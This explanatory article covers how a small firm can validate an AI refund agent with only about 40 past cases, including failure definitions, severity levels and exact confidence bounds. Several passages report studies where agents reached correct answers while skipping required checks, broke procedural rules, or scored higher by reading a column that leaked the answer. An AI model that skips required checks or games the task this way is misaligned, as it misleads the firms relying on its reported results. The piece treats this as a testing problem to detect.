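# Validating an AI agent for a narrow business workflow with little historical data

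## The task, the available data and what counts as a failure

Validating an AI agent means gathering evidence that it does its job correctly often enough for a firm to rely on it. Unlike a simple chatbot, an agent takes actions as well as answering questions. *The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026), a position paper on small and medium-sized companies, defines an agent as a system that can interpret a goal, split it into steps, find the relevant information, operate other software, monitor intermediate results, and deliver or carry out a result within set limits. An agent is usually built around a language model, the kind of program that runs ChatGPT. The firm adds written instructions and tools, such as a way to look up orders or issue a payment.

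A narrow workflow is one routine job, such as matching invoices to purchase orders or handling refund requests. It has a recognisable start, a few possible outcomes and rules that fit on a page or two. Koch and Wellbrock recommend agents for work that is frequent, digital, partly structured and easy to check, and where a mistake can do only limited damage. They advise against starting with high-value payments or employment decisions.

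An agent for a narrow workflow is easier to validate because it will receive fewer kinds of request. An obvious way to test software that makes decisions is to run it on hundreds or thousands of past cases with known answers, but a small firm may have only a few dozen.

### How firms check agents today

Small firms have taken up AI more slowly than large ones. Across the OECD's mostly rich member countries, 17.4% of small firms and 52.0% of large ones used AI in 2025 (OECD, 2026). In June 2026 the ONS, the UK's statistics office, found that 28% of businesses with fewer than ten staff used at least one AI technology, as did 35% of those with ten or more. Only a tenth of the AI-using businesses with ten or more staff called their use extensive. The government's *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026) found that, among firms with 10 to 49 staff that handle digital data, only 6% used AI for customer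 service chatbots.

The main source of evidence on how developers test agents is *Measuring Agents in Production* by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026). They collected 306 survey responses between 28 July and 29 October 2025, kept the 86 that concerned systems in production or pilot use, and separately interviewed 20 teams. Asked about evaluation methods, of which they could choose more than one, 74% of respondents named checking by people, 52% named a model judge (a language model that grades the agent's work and makes errors of its own) and 42% named fixed rules.

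Those percentages are based on only 31 answers, because respondents could skip questions. The 74% figure represents 23 respondents, and even if the sample were random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 86%. The sample wasn't random, because the researchers recruited through AI events, an online course and their own professional networks. The survey is decent evidence that people did much of the checking in late 2025, but poor evidence for more precise claims. It also wasn't specifically about small firms.

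Fifteen of the 20 teams interviewed had no fixed set of test tasks with expected outputs. They relied on user feedback, monitoring of the live system, and A/B tests, in which different users get different versions and the team compares the results. Of the other five, four assembled a test set from material they already had, such as logs and support tickets, and one wrote a test set from scratch. A small firm can copy the human checking, but A/B testing is mostly impractical because, at 15 requests a week, each version would get only seven or eight.

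### A wholesaler with forty past cases

Take an imaginary wholesaler of catering supplies with 12 staff. About 15 customers a week email to ask for a refund, and the owner wants an agent to deal with them. The agent would read the email, look up the order, apply the firm's refund policy, and then refund, refuse or pass the case to staff. The owner wrote the policy ten weeks ago. It fills one page and comes to this:

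- The customer must write within 30 days of delivery.
- If goods arrived damaged, wrong or short, the firm refunds the price of the affected items. A claim for damage needs a photograph.
- If the customer has changed their mind, the firm refunds once the warehouse has logged the return.
- Money goes back to the card that paid for the order.
- Staff decide any refund of £250 or more, and anything the page does not cover.

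A case is one piece of work for the agent, here one refund request from arrival to outcome. Roughly 150 cases have come in since the owner wrote the policy, and 40 of them are usable as tests because the firm still has the original email, the order record as it stood that day, and the decision with a reason. For most of the others, someone phoned the customer and the only record is an amount in the accounts.

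Low volume is the plainest cause of the shortage. Even with perfect records, a full year would yield only about 780 cases.

Unwritten decisions do as much damage. Staff may know that the owner always lets one loyal café off the 30-day limit, though no document mentions it. Koch and Wellbrock make the general point that a firm can buy a model but cannot outsource the tacit knowledge of how its own exceptions work. In the 40 usable cases, too, what staff did may not have followed the written policy, so the owner has to decide each case again and either add the exception to the page or reserve such cases for staff. Disputes are probably over-represented among the 40, because people write more down when a customer argues.

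Using refund emails as tests also raises privacy concerns, because they contain names, addresses and sometimes payment details, and testing usually means sending them to whichever company hosts the model. In the *UK Business Data Survey 2026*, 76% of firms with 10 to 49 staff held personal data about people other than their employees. Among all businesses with digital data, 73% said they would be uncomfortable with outside developers training AI on it. Although testing is different from training, the same worry may keep a firm from using its old emails at all, or lead it to remove details that the agent would need.

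Finally, the process is new. Before the owner wrote the policy, staff decided refunds by habit, so older decisions are a poor guide to what the agent should do now. Larger organisations have similar problems. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed in regulated fields had spent months collecting and labelling test data.

### Writing the definition of failure

Before testing the agent, the wholesaler should write down what counts as a failure. If it waits until it has seen the agent's work, it will be tempted to excuse whatever the agent did, and two members of staff may grade the same refund differently. Two people can quickly check the draft definition by separately grading the same ten past cases. Where they disagree, the definition or the policy is probably vague.

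A run is one attempt by the agent at one case. Grading the outcome means checking the final result, and grading the process means checking the steps that led to it. The definition of failure needs to cover both, and for the wholesaler it could have three parts.

When the agent finishes a case, the firm's records must show the right decision on the order. Any refund must appear once, for the right amount and to the right card. The customer must have one reply, and no other record may have changed. Handing a case to staff always counts as an acceptable outcome, and it is the only acceptable one for cases that the policy reserves for staff. The firm counts unnecessary hand-overs separately, because an agent that handed over every case would never fail but would be useless.

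Before deciding, the agent must open the matching order, check the delivery date and look for earlier refunds on that order. If the claim is for damage, it must also open the photograph. After paying, it must confirm that the payment went through before it writes to the customer.

The agent must not pay any card other than the original one, issue a refund of £250 or more, or reveal one customer's details to another. These prohibitions would fit well in the one-page "agent charter" that Koch and Wellbrock suggest, which also lists the agent's allowed actions, its purpose, its human owner and how to shut it down.

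Messages to customers need particular care because an agent can leave every record correct and still mislead someone. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) divides an agent's actions into reading data, changing data and sending messages. It then checks whether the actions followed the policy, whether statements about the policy were accurate, whether the agent did what its messages claimed, and whether the facts in its messages matched the data it had read. A reply promising that "your refund is on its way" when no payment exists fails the third check. A refusal that quotes a 14-day limit when the policy sets a different one fails the second, even if refusing was correct.

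A single count of failures would treat a blank field like a stolen payment, so each failure also gets a severity level:

| Level | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | A forbidden action, or any loss of money or personal data that staff probably cannot reverse | Paying a card that is not on the order; sending one customer's address to another |
| Serious | A wrong decision or false statement that staff can put right, or a skipped check that guards against one | Refusing a valid claim; refunding without looking for earlier refunds |
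| Minor | A lapse that could not affect money, personal data or what the customer believes | Leaving the "reason" field blank |

A run with several faults is graded at the level of its worst fault. The grader judges a skipped step by what the step is meant to prevent, regardless of what happened in that run. This second rule is the most debatable in the definition, and the first of two sample refunds shows why it matters.

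A café writes nine days after delivery to say that two of its six cartons of cups arrived crushed, and attaches a photograph. Each carton cost £14. The agent opens the order and the photograph, checks the date, refunds £28 to the original card, confirms the payment and sends an accurate reply. It doesn't check for earlier refunds on the order. There were none, so the final state is correct. The run is still a serious failure under the definition, because the skipped check is the one that stops the firm from paying twice.

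In the second case, a gym reports a missing box worth £46 and asks for the refund on a new card because the old one has expired. The agent completes every required step. It confirms in the delivery record that a box was missing and pays £46 to the new card. The refund was due and the amount is correct, but the run is a critical failure because anyone who got into the gym's email account could have sent the same request. The policy has no rule for expired cards, so the agent should have passed the case to staff.

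A grader who looked only at the decision and the amount would have passed both runs.

### Right answers by the wrong route

In published tests, agents reach correct answers without making the required checks often enough to change the results. In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters (2026) tested four open-weight models in July and August 2026 on SOP-Bench, a benchmark built from written business procedures. Each model received the full procedure for know-your-customer work, the checks a firm makes on another business before dealing with it, and attempted 90 tasks. The models bypassed the prescribed checks in between 31% and 49% of their correct answers.

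In their introduction Schabert and Peters describe these as answers produced without a single prescribed check. The measure behind the figures is looser. It counts a run as a bypass if the agent used fewer than half of the expected tools, so some of these runs may have included a check or two. With that qualification, this is what their counts do to the scores:

| Model | Correct answers, of 90 | Of these, bypassed the checks | Score by outcome alone | Score without the bypasses |
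|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 50 | 22 | 56% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 73 | 36 | 81% | 41% |
| GLM 5 | 65 | 20 | 72% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 71 | 34 | 79% | 41% |

A firm choosing by outcome would have picked DeepSeek, but GLM comes first if only answers backed by at least half of the expected checks are counted. This procedure was the worst of the 12 compared. Across all 12, bypasses made up only 2.4% to 6.8% of correct answers. A firm with one workflow cannot know in advance which end of that range it is on.

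Grading only the outcome misses skipped checks because a narrow workflow has few possible answers, and some are much more common than others. Suppose 28 of the wholesaler's 40 past cases ended in a refund. An agent that approved every request without opening an order would make the right decision in 70% of them. The checks matter most for unusual requests, and a small test may contain none. If one request in a hundred asks for money that the firm has already paid back, there is about a two-in-three chance that 40 cases include no such request. A grader who looks only at outcomes would then see no wrong decision caused by skipping that check. A grader who reads the log of the agent's actions can see the missing check in any ordinary case, so grading the process provides more information from each case.

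The answer can also leak into the test. In another SOP-Bench procedure, on warehouse inspection, one of the simulated tools disagreed with the answer key in 62 of 150 cases. Schabert and Peters found that an agent that followed the procedure scored 45%, while one that skipped the tools and read an input column that hinted at the answer scored 57%. The wholesaler could easily make the same mistake by testing the agent on today's order records, which already include the old refunds. A usable case needs the record as it stood on the day.

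Other tests from 2026 support this, though their numbers vary widely. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that act on behalf of patients, 921 of 1,974 runs reached every required outcome, but 254 of those 921 (28%) broke at least one procedural rule. That share rose from 11% on the easiest tasks to 45% on the hardest. Cao and colleagues used a model to grade runs on τ-bench, which simulates airline and retail customer service, including refunds, and found violations in 27% to 78% of apparent successes. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports violations in 48 of 58 perfect-scoring runs (83%) by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now an old model.

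The 83% should be read with care because some of the violations were minor. In 11 instances, the agent did arithmetic in its reply when the rules required a calculator tool, which is worth knowing but much less serious than paying a stranger. The share of runs that "break procedure" depends heavily on how many rules there are and how minor they are, which is a good reason to report failures by severity.

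An agent may find a good route that nobody thought of, and a strict checklist would mark it wrong, which is a reasonable objection to grading the process at all. Cao and colleagues found task definitions in τ-bench that left out legitimate routes. The wholesaler can mostly avoid this problem by requiring only the steps that protect something, and specifying their order only where it matters. For example, the agent has to look for earlier refunds before paying, but it can open the photograph before or after the order.

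Better instructions can raise an agent's score without stopping it from skipping checks. When Schabert and Peters rewrote the procedures with explicit requirements, thresholds and named tools, DeepSeek's average score rose from 61% to 83%. The bypassed share of its correct answers also rose, from 0.3% to 5.1%, apparently because the clearer rules made the answers easier to infer without checking. Building the most important checks into the software is safer. For example, the wholesaler's payment tool could stay locked until the agent has looked for earlier refunds.

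### How the agent can fail, and how often it will

Once failure is defined, testing can show how the agent can fail and how often it will. These two questions require different test cases, though they are easy to confuse.

To find out how the agent can fail, the wholesaler needs difficult cases. Staff can invent them or ask a language model to, and the source hardly matters because a single failure is enough to show that a problem exists. If staff write 20 difficult emails and the agent fails on five, the wholesaler has up to five problems to fix. It cannot conclude that the agent will fail on 25% of the emails it receives, because nobody knows how often such difficult emails arrive.

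The agent's failure rate is the share of future real cases on which it would go wrong. Estimating it takes a representative sample, in which each kind of request appears about as often as in real work. The cases must also be fresh, meaning that nobody used them to build, tune or repair the agent. Even such a sample can leave out some kinds of request. If none of the 40 past customers asked for money on a different card, 40 correct runs are very little evidence of how the agent would handle that request.

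The failure rate should be calculated separately for each severity level. At 780 cases a year, a 5% rate means 39 failures, which would be a nuisance if they were blank fields but might end the project if they were payments to the wrong card.

For some failures, the rate among ordinary customers does not matter. If the agent will pay a new card whenever someone asks politely, a fraudster who finds out can ask every day. A single test run in which the agent does this is reason enough to block the action, however rare such requests have been.

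Both questions also have to be answered from the same 40 cases. Once the owner studies a case to improve the agent's instructions, it can no longer count towards the failure rate. Staff can write additional awkward cases in an afternoon, but only 15 new real cases arrive each week.

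## What a small number of tests can show

Suppose the wholesaler runs its agent once on each of the 40 usable cases and finds no serious or critical failures. The true failure rate could still be above zero. An agent that fails on 2% of real requests would handle 40 of them without a failure about 45% of the time. With a 5% failure rate, this would happen 13% of the time, and with a 10% rate, only 1.5% of the time. This result is therefore strong evidence against a 10% failure rate but weak evidence against a 2% one.

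The upper bound is the highest failure rate that the results cannot rule out. The results rule out a rate if an agent with that failure rate would do this well less than 5% of the time.

### A clean test

Call the agent's true failure rate p. The agent handles one case correctly with probability 1 − p, and n cases in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the value of p that brings this probability down to 5%:

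(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 40 clean cases, 0.05^(1/40) is 0.928, so the bound is 7.2%.

The rule of three gives an estimate of p without a calculator. Taking logarithms of the first equation gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), and ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is roughly 3/n. This estimate is slightly higher than the full formula's result, so it errs on the side of caution.

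| Cases, all correct | Upper bound | Rule of three | Failures a year at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% | 202 |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% | 109 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | 74 |
| 40 | 7.2% | 7.5% | 56 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% | 38 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% | 23 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% | 8 |

The last column multiplies the bound by the wholesaler's 780 requests a year.

A firm can also start from the claim it wants to make and work out how many clean cases it needs. Rearranging the formula gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), rounded up. To claim a failure rate of at most 5%, the wholesaler needs 59 clean cases, which would take about four weeks to collect at 15 requests a week. A claim of 1% needs 299 cases, or about 20 weeks, and a claim of 0.1% needs 2,995, or nearly four years. The longest test is impractical because the refund policy and the model behind the agent would both change long before it finished.

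The bound accounts only for chance in which cases came up. It holds only if the cases are a representative sample, and the wholesaler's 40 probably include too many disputes. The true failure rate may be lower than the test suggests if disputes are harder than average, or higher if the missing requests, which staff settled by phone, were the unusual ones. No formula can correct for this without more information about the missing cases. The calculation also requires the cases to be independent, so running each of the 40 ten times does not produce 400 cases, as the next section explains.

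### One or more failures

When the agent fails on some cases, the same reasoning applies with a little more arithmetic. The bound is now the failure rate at which the agent would have had a 5% chance of doing this well or better. Take one failure in 60 cases. Doing this well or better means either no failures, or exactly one, which could have been any of the 60:

(1 − p)^60 + 60 × p × (1 − p)^59 = 0.05

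If one of the 60 test cases fails, the 95% upper bound on the agent's failure rate is 7.7%, compared with 4.9% if none fail. The wholesaler then cannot rule out as many as 60 failures a year, up from 38.

This is the one-sided form of the Clopper–Pearson method, which C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson published in 1934. People call it "exact" because it uses the true probability of each possible number of failures instead of an approximation. The zero-failure formula is a special case.

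For one or more failures there is usually no neat formula for p, but a spreadsheet can find it. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, give the bound as a percentile of the Beta distribution, a family of curves over the range from 0 to 1. For k failures in n cases, the spreadsheet formula is BETA.INV(0.95, k+1, n−k). These are the results for tests of a size that a small firm might manage:

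| Cases | No failures | 1 failure | 2 failures | 3 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 21.6% | 28.3% | 34.4% |
| 40 | 7.2% | 11.3% | 14.9% | 18.3% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 10.1% | 12.4% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 6.2% | 7.6% |

Statistical software often reports a two-sided interval by default, with 2.5% of the risk at each end. For 40 clean cases, the upper end of that interval is 8.8%, while the one-sided limit is 7.2%. Both figures are correct, but a firm that only wants to know how bad the agent might be should use the one-sided limit.

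After a failure, the wholesaler should find the cause and fix it, but it cannot then discount the failure and report 60 cases without one. The earlier results came from a different agent, and the case that exposed the fault is no longer an independent test because it guided the repair.

Small tests can also reject good agents. If the wholesaler insists on 59 clean cases, an agent with a true failure rate of 1% has only a 55% chance of passing. Allowing a failure or two, and testing more cases to compensate, gives a good agent a better chance without making it easier for a bad one:

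| Rule | Weeks of requests | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1% | Chance of passing if it is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failures in 59 cases | 4 | 55% | 5% |
| At most 1 in 93 | 6 | 76% | 5% |
| At most 2 in 124 | 8 | 87% | 5% |

The wholesaler has to choose one of these rules before the test begins. If it starts with the first, sees a failure at case 40 and switches to the second, the agent gets two chances to pass and the 5% no longer holds. The section on shadow mode deals with firms that want to check results as they arrive.

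### What 95% confidence means

The 95% describes how often the method works. If many firms each tested an agent and calculated the bound this way, at least 95% of them would get a bound no lower than their agent's true failure rate. The rest would get a bound that is too low, and they could not tell this from the test alone.

The probability that this particular agent fails on less than 7.2% of requests depends on what the agent was likely to be like before the test, so the bound alone doesn't show that this probability is 95%. Imagine a supplier that sells two kinds of agent, good ones that fail on 1% of requests and bad ones that fail on 10%. If nine in ten of its agents are bad, an agent that passes all 40 cases still has about a one-in-six chance of being bad. If nine in ten are good, the chance is about one in 400, even though the test result and the bound are the same. A firm that wants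 a probability has to state what it believed before the test, and a later section covers how to do so responsibly.

After 40 cases without an error, the true error rate could be 7%, 0.1% or anything in between, and the test gives little basis for choosing among these rates. An owner who tells staff that "the agent gets 7% of refunds wrong" has mistaken the upper bound for a best guess.

The choice of 95% is a convention. From the same 40 clean cases, the bound is 5.6% at 90% confidence and 10.9% at 99%, so a bound quoted without its confidence level means very little. GS and colleagues usefully separate the confidence level from the highest failure rate that a firm will tolerate. The wholesaler might decide to tolerate a 5% rate of serious failures and require 95% confidence that the agent's rate is lower. The tolerable rate is a business decision about refunds, while the confidence level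 depends on how often the owner is willing to be misled by a lucky test result.

The more agents a firm tests, the more likely it is that an unreliable one will pass by luck. If the wholesaler tried 20 versions of its instructions, each producing an agent with a true failure rate of 7.2%, it should expect about one of them to pass all 40 cases. Picking that version and quoting a 7.2% bound would be misleading, even though the arithmetic is correct, so the firm would need to test the chosen version on new cases.

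### Turning the rate into a yearly count

Percentages make small tests look better than they are. An owner who finds "at most 7.2%" fairly reassuring would probably not be reassured by "we cannot rule out 56 wrong refunds a year". The count also makes it easier to estimate how much time corrections would take, because the owner knows roughly how long it takes to correct one refund.

If the true failure rate equals the bound, the agent would fail an average of 56 times a year. The number in a given year would typically be between about 42 and 70.

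By the rule of three, a firm needs about three years' worth of clean cases to rule out an average of more than one failure a year, whatever its volume of requests. A busier firm collects cases faster, but it also needs more of them because the agent has more chances to fail each year. For the wholesaler, three years is about 2,340 cases.

This matters most for critical failures. If the agent made no critical failures in 40 cases, the upper bound on the critical failure rate is also 7.2%, because the formula does not include severity. On this evidence alone, the wholesaler cannot rule out 56 payments a year to the wrong card. It may have good reasons to think the real number is far lower. For example, the payment tool might reject any card that is not on the order. Those reasons come from the system's design, and the 40 test results add very little to them.

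The wholesaler should report each severity level separately, but each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low. With three levels, the chance that at least one bound is too low could be as high as 15%. To be 95% confident in all three together, the wholesaler can replace 0.05 in the formula with 0.05/3, which raises the bound after 40 clean cases from 7.2% to 9.7%.

### Why the textbook interval fails

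Many introductory statistics courses teach a different interval. It takes the observed rate and adds and subtracts a margin:

observed rate ± 1.96 × √(observed rate × (1 − observed rate) / n)

This formula relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results follows a bell curve. It works well with thousands of cases and a rate near 50%, but a firm testing an agent it hopes to use has far fewer cases and a rate closer to 0% or 100%.

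After a perfect score, the standard margin-of-error formula gives a margin of zero because the observed failure rate is zero. The interval is then 0% to 0%, whether the agent passed four cases or 40. With one failure in 40 cases, the 95% interval runs from −2.3% to 7.3%, although a failure rate can't be negative. The upper end is also too low. A one-sided 95% version of the formula gives an upper limit of 6.6%, while the exact method gives 11.3%.

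The textbook formula calculates the margin of error from the observed failure rate, so a test with no failures gives a margin of zero. When failures are rare, a small test will often contain none. If an agent fails on 5% of requests and the firm tests 15 cases, there is a 46% chance of no failures. The interval would then be 0% to 0%, which excludes the true rate of 5%.

The bootstrap, a popular alternative, has the same weakness. A computer draws many new samples from the test results, putting each result back after drawing it, and measures how much the failure rate varies across the samples. This avoids assuming a bell curve. But if all 40 results are correct, every new sample is also 40 correct results, so the failure rate doesn't vary.

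Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, measured how much this matters for tests of language models. They drew 100 true success rates uniformly at random between 0% and 100%. For each rate, they simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000 tests. They measured each kind of interval's coverage, which is how often it contained the true rate. A 95% interval should have 95% coverage, but with 100 questions the textbook interval had 92.5%.

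In the simulation, the textbook interval missed the true failure rate 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. It would miss more often in a firm's own test, because the simulation spread the true rates evenly and only about a tenth of the simulated models failed less than 10% of the time. An agent good enough to use should be in that tenth, where the interval is least reliable. An agent that fails on 2% of requests has a 13% chance of handling 100 cases without a failure, and the textbook interval misses the true rate every time that happens.

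The problem also occurs with real results. Bowyer and colleagues recalculated the error bars for a 20-question test from the software company LangChain, in which agents spelled strings of letters using 26 tools, one for each letter. The textbook error bars had zero width for some models and extended beyond the possible range of scores for others.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran simulations that are closer to a small firm's situation. For pass-or-fail results, he used 12 true pass rates between 2% and 98%, including several near the ends, and simulated 2,000 tests for each combination of pass rate and test size. At 15 cases, the average coverage of the nominally 95% intervals was:

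| Interval | Simulated results | Results sampled from real benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 69.1% | 84.9% |
| Bootstrap | 69.4% | 85.5% |
| Wilson | 95.6% | 96.1% |

For the second column, Arawjo drew small samples from much larger sets of benchmark results and treated the score on the full set as the true score. The textbook and bootstrap intervals did better on these samples, presumably because fewer of the true scores were close to 0% or 100%, but they still missed the true score about three times as often as they should have. Adding cases helps slowly. In the simulated results, bootstrap intervals contained the true score only 91.4% of the time at 100 cases, and only 17% of the time in the worst combination of pass rate and test size. Arawjo strongly advises against using bootstrap intervals for tests with fewer than 100 cases.

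The two studies agree closely on the main point, and the reason for the failure is simple enough to check by hand. So a small firm can rule out the textbook and bootstrap intervals with some confidence, but it's less clear what should replace them.

### Wilson, Bayesian and exact intervals

The Wilson interval, which Edwin Wilson published in 1927, also uses the bell curve, but it tests each possible true rate and keeps those under which the observed result would not be surprising. The margin is calculated from the rate being tested, so it doesn't shrink to zero after a perfect score. With no failures, the one-sided Wilson bound is 2.71/(n + 2.71), or 6.3% for 40 cases.

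The Bayesian interval starts with a belief about the failure rate (the prior) and updates it using the test results. Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate between 0% and 100% as equally likely. After k failures in n cases, the updated belief is a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1. The exact bound uses k + 1 and n − k, so the Bayesian bound for 40 cases, for example, is the same as the exact bound for 41 cases with the same number of failures.

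Here are the one-sided 95% upper bounds from all four methods:

| Result | Textbook | Wilson | Bayesian, uniform prior | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 failures in 40 | 0% | 6.3% | 7.0% | 7.2% |
| 1 failure in 40 | 6.6% | 10.5% | 11.1% | 11.3% |
| 0 failures in 60 | 0% | 4.3% | 4.8% | 4.9% |
| 1 failure in 60 | 4.4% | 7.1% | 7.5% | 7.7% |

The three columns other than the textbook one differ only modestly, so the wholesaler would draw roughly the same conclusion from any of them. Getting a representative sample matters much more than choosing between them.

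Still, experts disagree about which interval is best. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval and call the exact one too wide in practice. Arawjo also chooses Wilson for pass-or-fail results. Because the number of failures has to be a whole number, no simple rule can give exactly 95% coverage at every true failure rate. The exact method guarantees at least 95% at every rate by using wider intervals, which give more than 95% at most rates. In Arawjo's simulations, its coverage averaged 97.6% and its intervals were about 10% wider than Wilson's. A wider interval can lead a firm to overestimate the risk and keep staff on refunds that the agent could have handled well.

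GS and colleagues, by contrast, chose the exact bound for *CORE-RL*, a procedure for accepting or rejecting control software that a supplier delivers as a sealed product. Because their concern is safety, they want a guarantee that holds for any number of tests and any true failure rate. In Arawjo's results, coverage at the least favourable combination of pass rate and test size fell to 90.8% for Wilson, 89.0% for a Bayesian interval called Jeffreys and 81.0% for another Bayesian interval. The exact interval never fell below 95.0%. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same trade-off from its own simulations, where the Wilson interval was slightly narrower but the exact interval always reached at least 95% coverage.

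The exact one-sided bound seems the better choice for a safety claim. Average coverage is a sensible standard for a researcher who publishes hundreds of intervals, some a little too narrow and others a little too wide. But the wholesaler has only one agent, with one unknown failure rate that it hopes is close to zero.

The objection about width is also weakest in the situation that matters most here, a clean test with a one-sided bound. Suppose an agent's true failure rate equals the upper bound a method reports after 40 cases with no failures. If the bound comes from the exact method, the agent has a 5% chance of passing all 40 cases, which matches the stated 95% confidence. The chance is 5.4% with the Bayesian method and 7.3% with Wilson. So after a clean test, the exact bound isn't too high, and the Wilson bound is a little too low.

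The exact method also requires few extra cases. To claim a failure rate of at most 5%, the wholesaler needs 52 clean cases with Wilson and 59 with the exact method. The seven extra cases are about three days of refund requests.

The Wilson method is still a good choice when too much caution would be as unhelpful as too little, such as when the owner wants to estimate how often the agent hands cases to staff. Nobody relies on the top of that range to keep customers' money safe. The firm should choose its method before seeing the results. Otherwise it will be tempted to use Wilson whenever the exact bound lands just above its limit.

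### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance now calls for evaluators to report uncertainty but gives them little help in choosing a method. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the European Union, published *Best Practice* in 2026. The document calls for results with "standard errors, confidence intervals, or credible intervals" (credible intervals are the Bayesian kind). It is written for outside evaluators who run automated tests of language models. Its scope formally excludes tests of agents, though it notes that many of its practices apply to them too.

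A small firm could follow that advice exactly and still mislead itself. The standard error is the square-root part of the textbook formula, so it is zero after a perfect score. The firm could satisfy the guidance by reporting "100% correct, standard error 0", even though the failure rate could be as high as 7.2%. Arawjo similarly complains that guidelines often call for better statistics without saying which methods work on small tests.

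The same document recommends a power analysis, where possible, to decide how many test items to use. This means working out in advance how likely the test is to give a useful answer, as in the comparison of 59, 93 and 124 cases above. It also recommends that evaluators who adjust their prompts do so on data kept separate from the final test. As a starting point it suggests using 20–30% of the items for the final test, but it says the absolute size of each set matters more than the percentages. For the wholesaler, that share would be only eight to 12 of its 40 cases, and even 12 clean cases give an upper bound of 22%. The wholesaler would do better to tune the agent on a handful of real cases and some invented ones, and keep most of the 40 for the final test.

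In the US, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft guidance on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, says the draft covers AI agents as well as language models and lists organisations that deploy AI among the draft's main readers. One of the draft's three parts covers analysing and reporting results. The guidance is voluntary, and the international document still cited the draft in July.

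A separate NIST publication, AI 800-3, recommends a more elaborate statistical model that estimates how hard each test question is as well as how good each AI model is. It demonstrates the method on 22 AI models and three large benchmarks. A firm with one agent and 40 cases has far too little data to estimate the difficulty of each case, so the exact bound is a better fit.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's federal industry department (ISED), asks evaluators to share enough for others to understand, trust and use the results responsibly. For an upper bound, that means giving at least the number of cases, the number of failures at each severity level, the method and the confidence level. Readers can then check the figure in a spreadsheet. They also need to know how the firm chose the cases, which they can't verify by calculation.

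## Repeated runs, reused cases and tests of single steps

Running an agent is cheap, so a firm with 20 cases could run each one five times and report 100 results. If all 100 were correct, the formula for a clean test would give an upper bound of 3.0% on the error rate, compared with 13.9% for 20 results. The 13.9% bound is much closer to the truth, because an agent that misunderstands the policy on short deliveries will probably get a short-delivery case wrong all five times. If it refunds a crushed carton correctly once, four more correct refunds of the same carton provide hardly any evidence about other kinds of request.

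Repeated runs measure how consistently the agent handles the same request, but they don't improve coverage, which is the range of requests tested.

### What repeated runs are worth

The effective sample size is the number of independent tests that would give as precise an estimate as the repeated runs do:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

In the formula, n is the total number of runs, m is the number of runs per case, and r is the correlation between two runs of the same case. An r of 0 means the result of one run does not help predict the next, and an r of 1 means all runs of a case have the same result. For 20 cases run five times each with r = 0.8, the formula gives 100 / (1 + 4 × 0.8), or about 24, and even a thousand runs per case would not raise this above 25. The 80 extra runs are therefore worth about four new cases, fewer than the wholesaler receives in two working days.

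The formula for the effective sample size comes from splitting the variance of the scores into two parts. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) separate the variance between cases, B, which exists because some cases are harder than others, from the variance between runs of the same case, W. With c cases and m runs of each, the variance of the average score is B/c + W/(c × m), so extra runs shrink only the second term. Setting r = B/(B + W) and rearranging gives the effective sample size.

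In the paper's example, B is five times W and the budget is 400 runs. Running 100 cases four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten cases 40 times each. The paper also gives a simpler error formula, which would make a firm overconfident because it divides by the total number of runs as if all of them were independent.

Measured correlations between runs of the same task vary, but they are usually too high to ignore. Mustahsan and colleagues found values from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a test of general assistants that search the web and read files. GPT-5's values were between 0.75 and 0.77 on the two easier levels. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports eight runs of a small coding agent on each of 128 tasks. The agent failed 83 tasks in all eight runs, solved ten in all eight, and had mixed results on the other 35. The paper's variance figures imply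 a correlation of about 0.66, which makes the 1,024 runs about as informative as 180 independent tests.

For 20 cases run five times each, the correlation changes the result as follows:

| Correlation between runs | Effective sample size | Upper bound if all 100 runs are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3.0% |
| 0.3 | 45 | 6.4% |
| 0.5 | 33 | 8.6% |
| 0.8 | 24 | 11.8% |
| 1 | 20 | 13.9% |

If no runs fail, the firm can't estimate the correlation, so it can't tell which row applies. It should use the last row and count cases instead of runs. That bound holds whatever the correlation is, because an agent can't be more likely to pass all five runs of a case than to pass a single run. If some runs fail, a cautious rule is to count a case as failed when any of its runs fails. One failed case in 20 gives an upper bound of 21.6%.

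Different cases can be correlated too. If one faulty batch of plates produced eight complaints, the agent will probably get nearly all of them right or nearly all wrong. The same formula applies to such a group, called a cluster, with m as the number of cases in it. Forty cases in ten clusters of four, with a correlation of 0.5, give as much information as 16 independent ones. Bowyer and colleagues simulated clustered tests and found that the usual error bars were too narrow when the test was small, even after the standard correction for clusters. The wholesaler can avoid the problem by keeping one complaint from each incident.

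### Consistency and pass^k

Repeated runs are still worth doing because they can expose intermittent faults. If the agent fails on a particular case one time in five, a single run will miss the fault 80% of the time and five runs will miss it 33% of the time.

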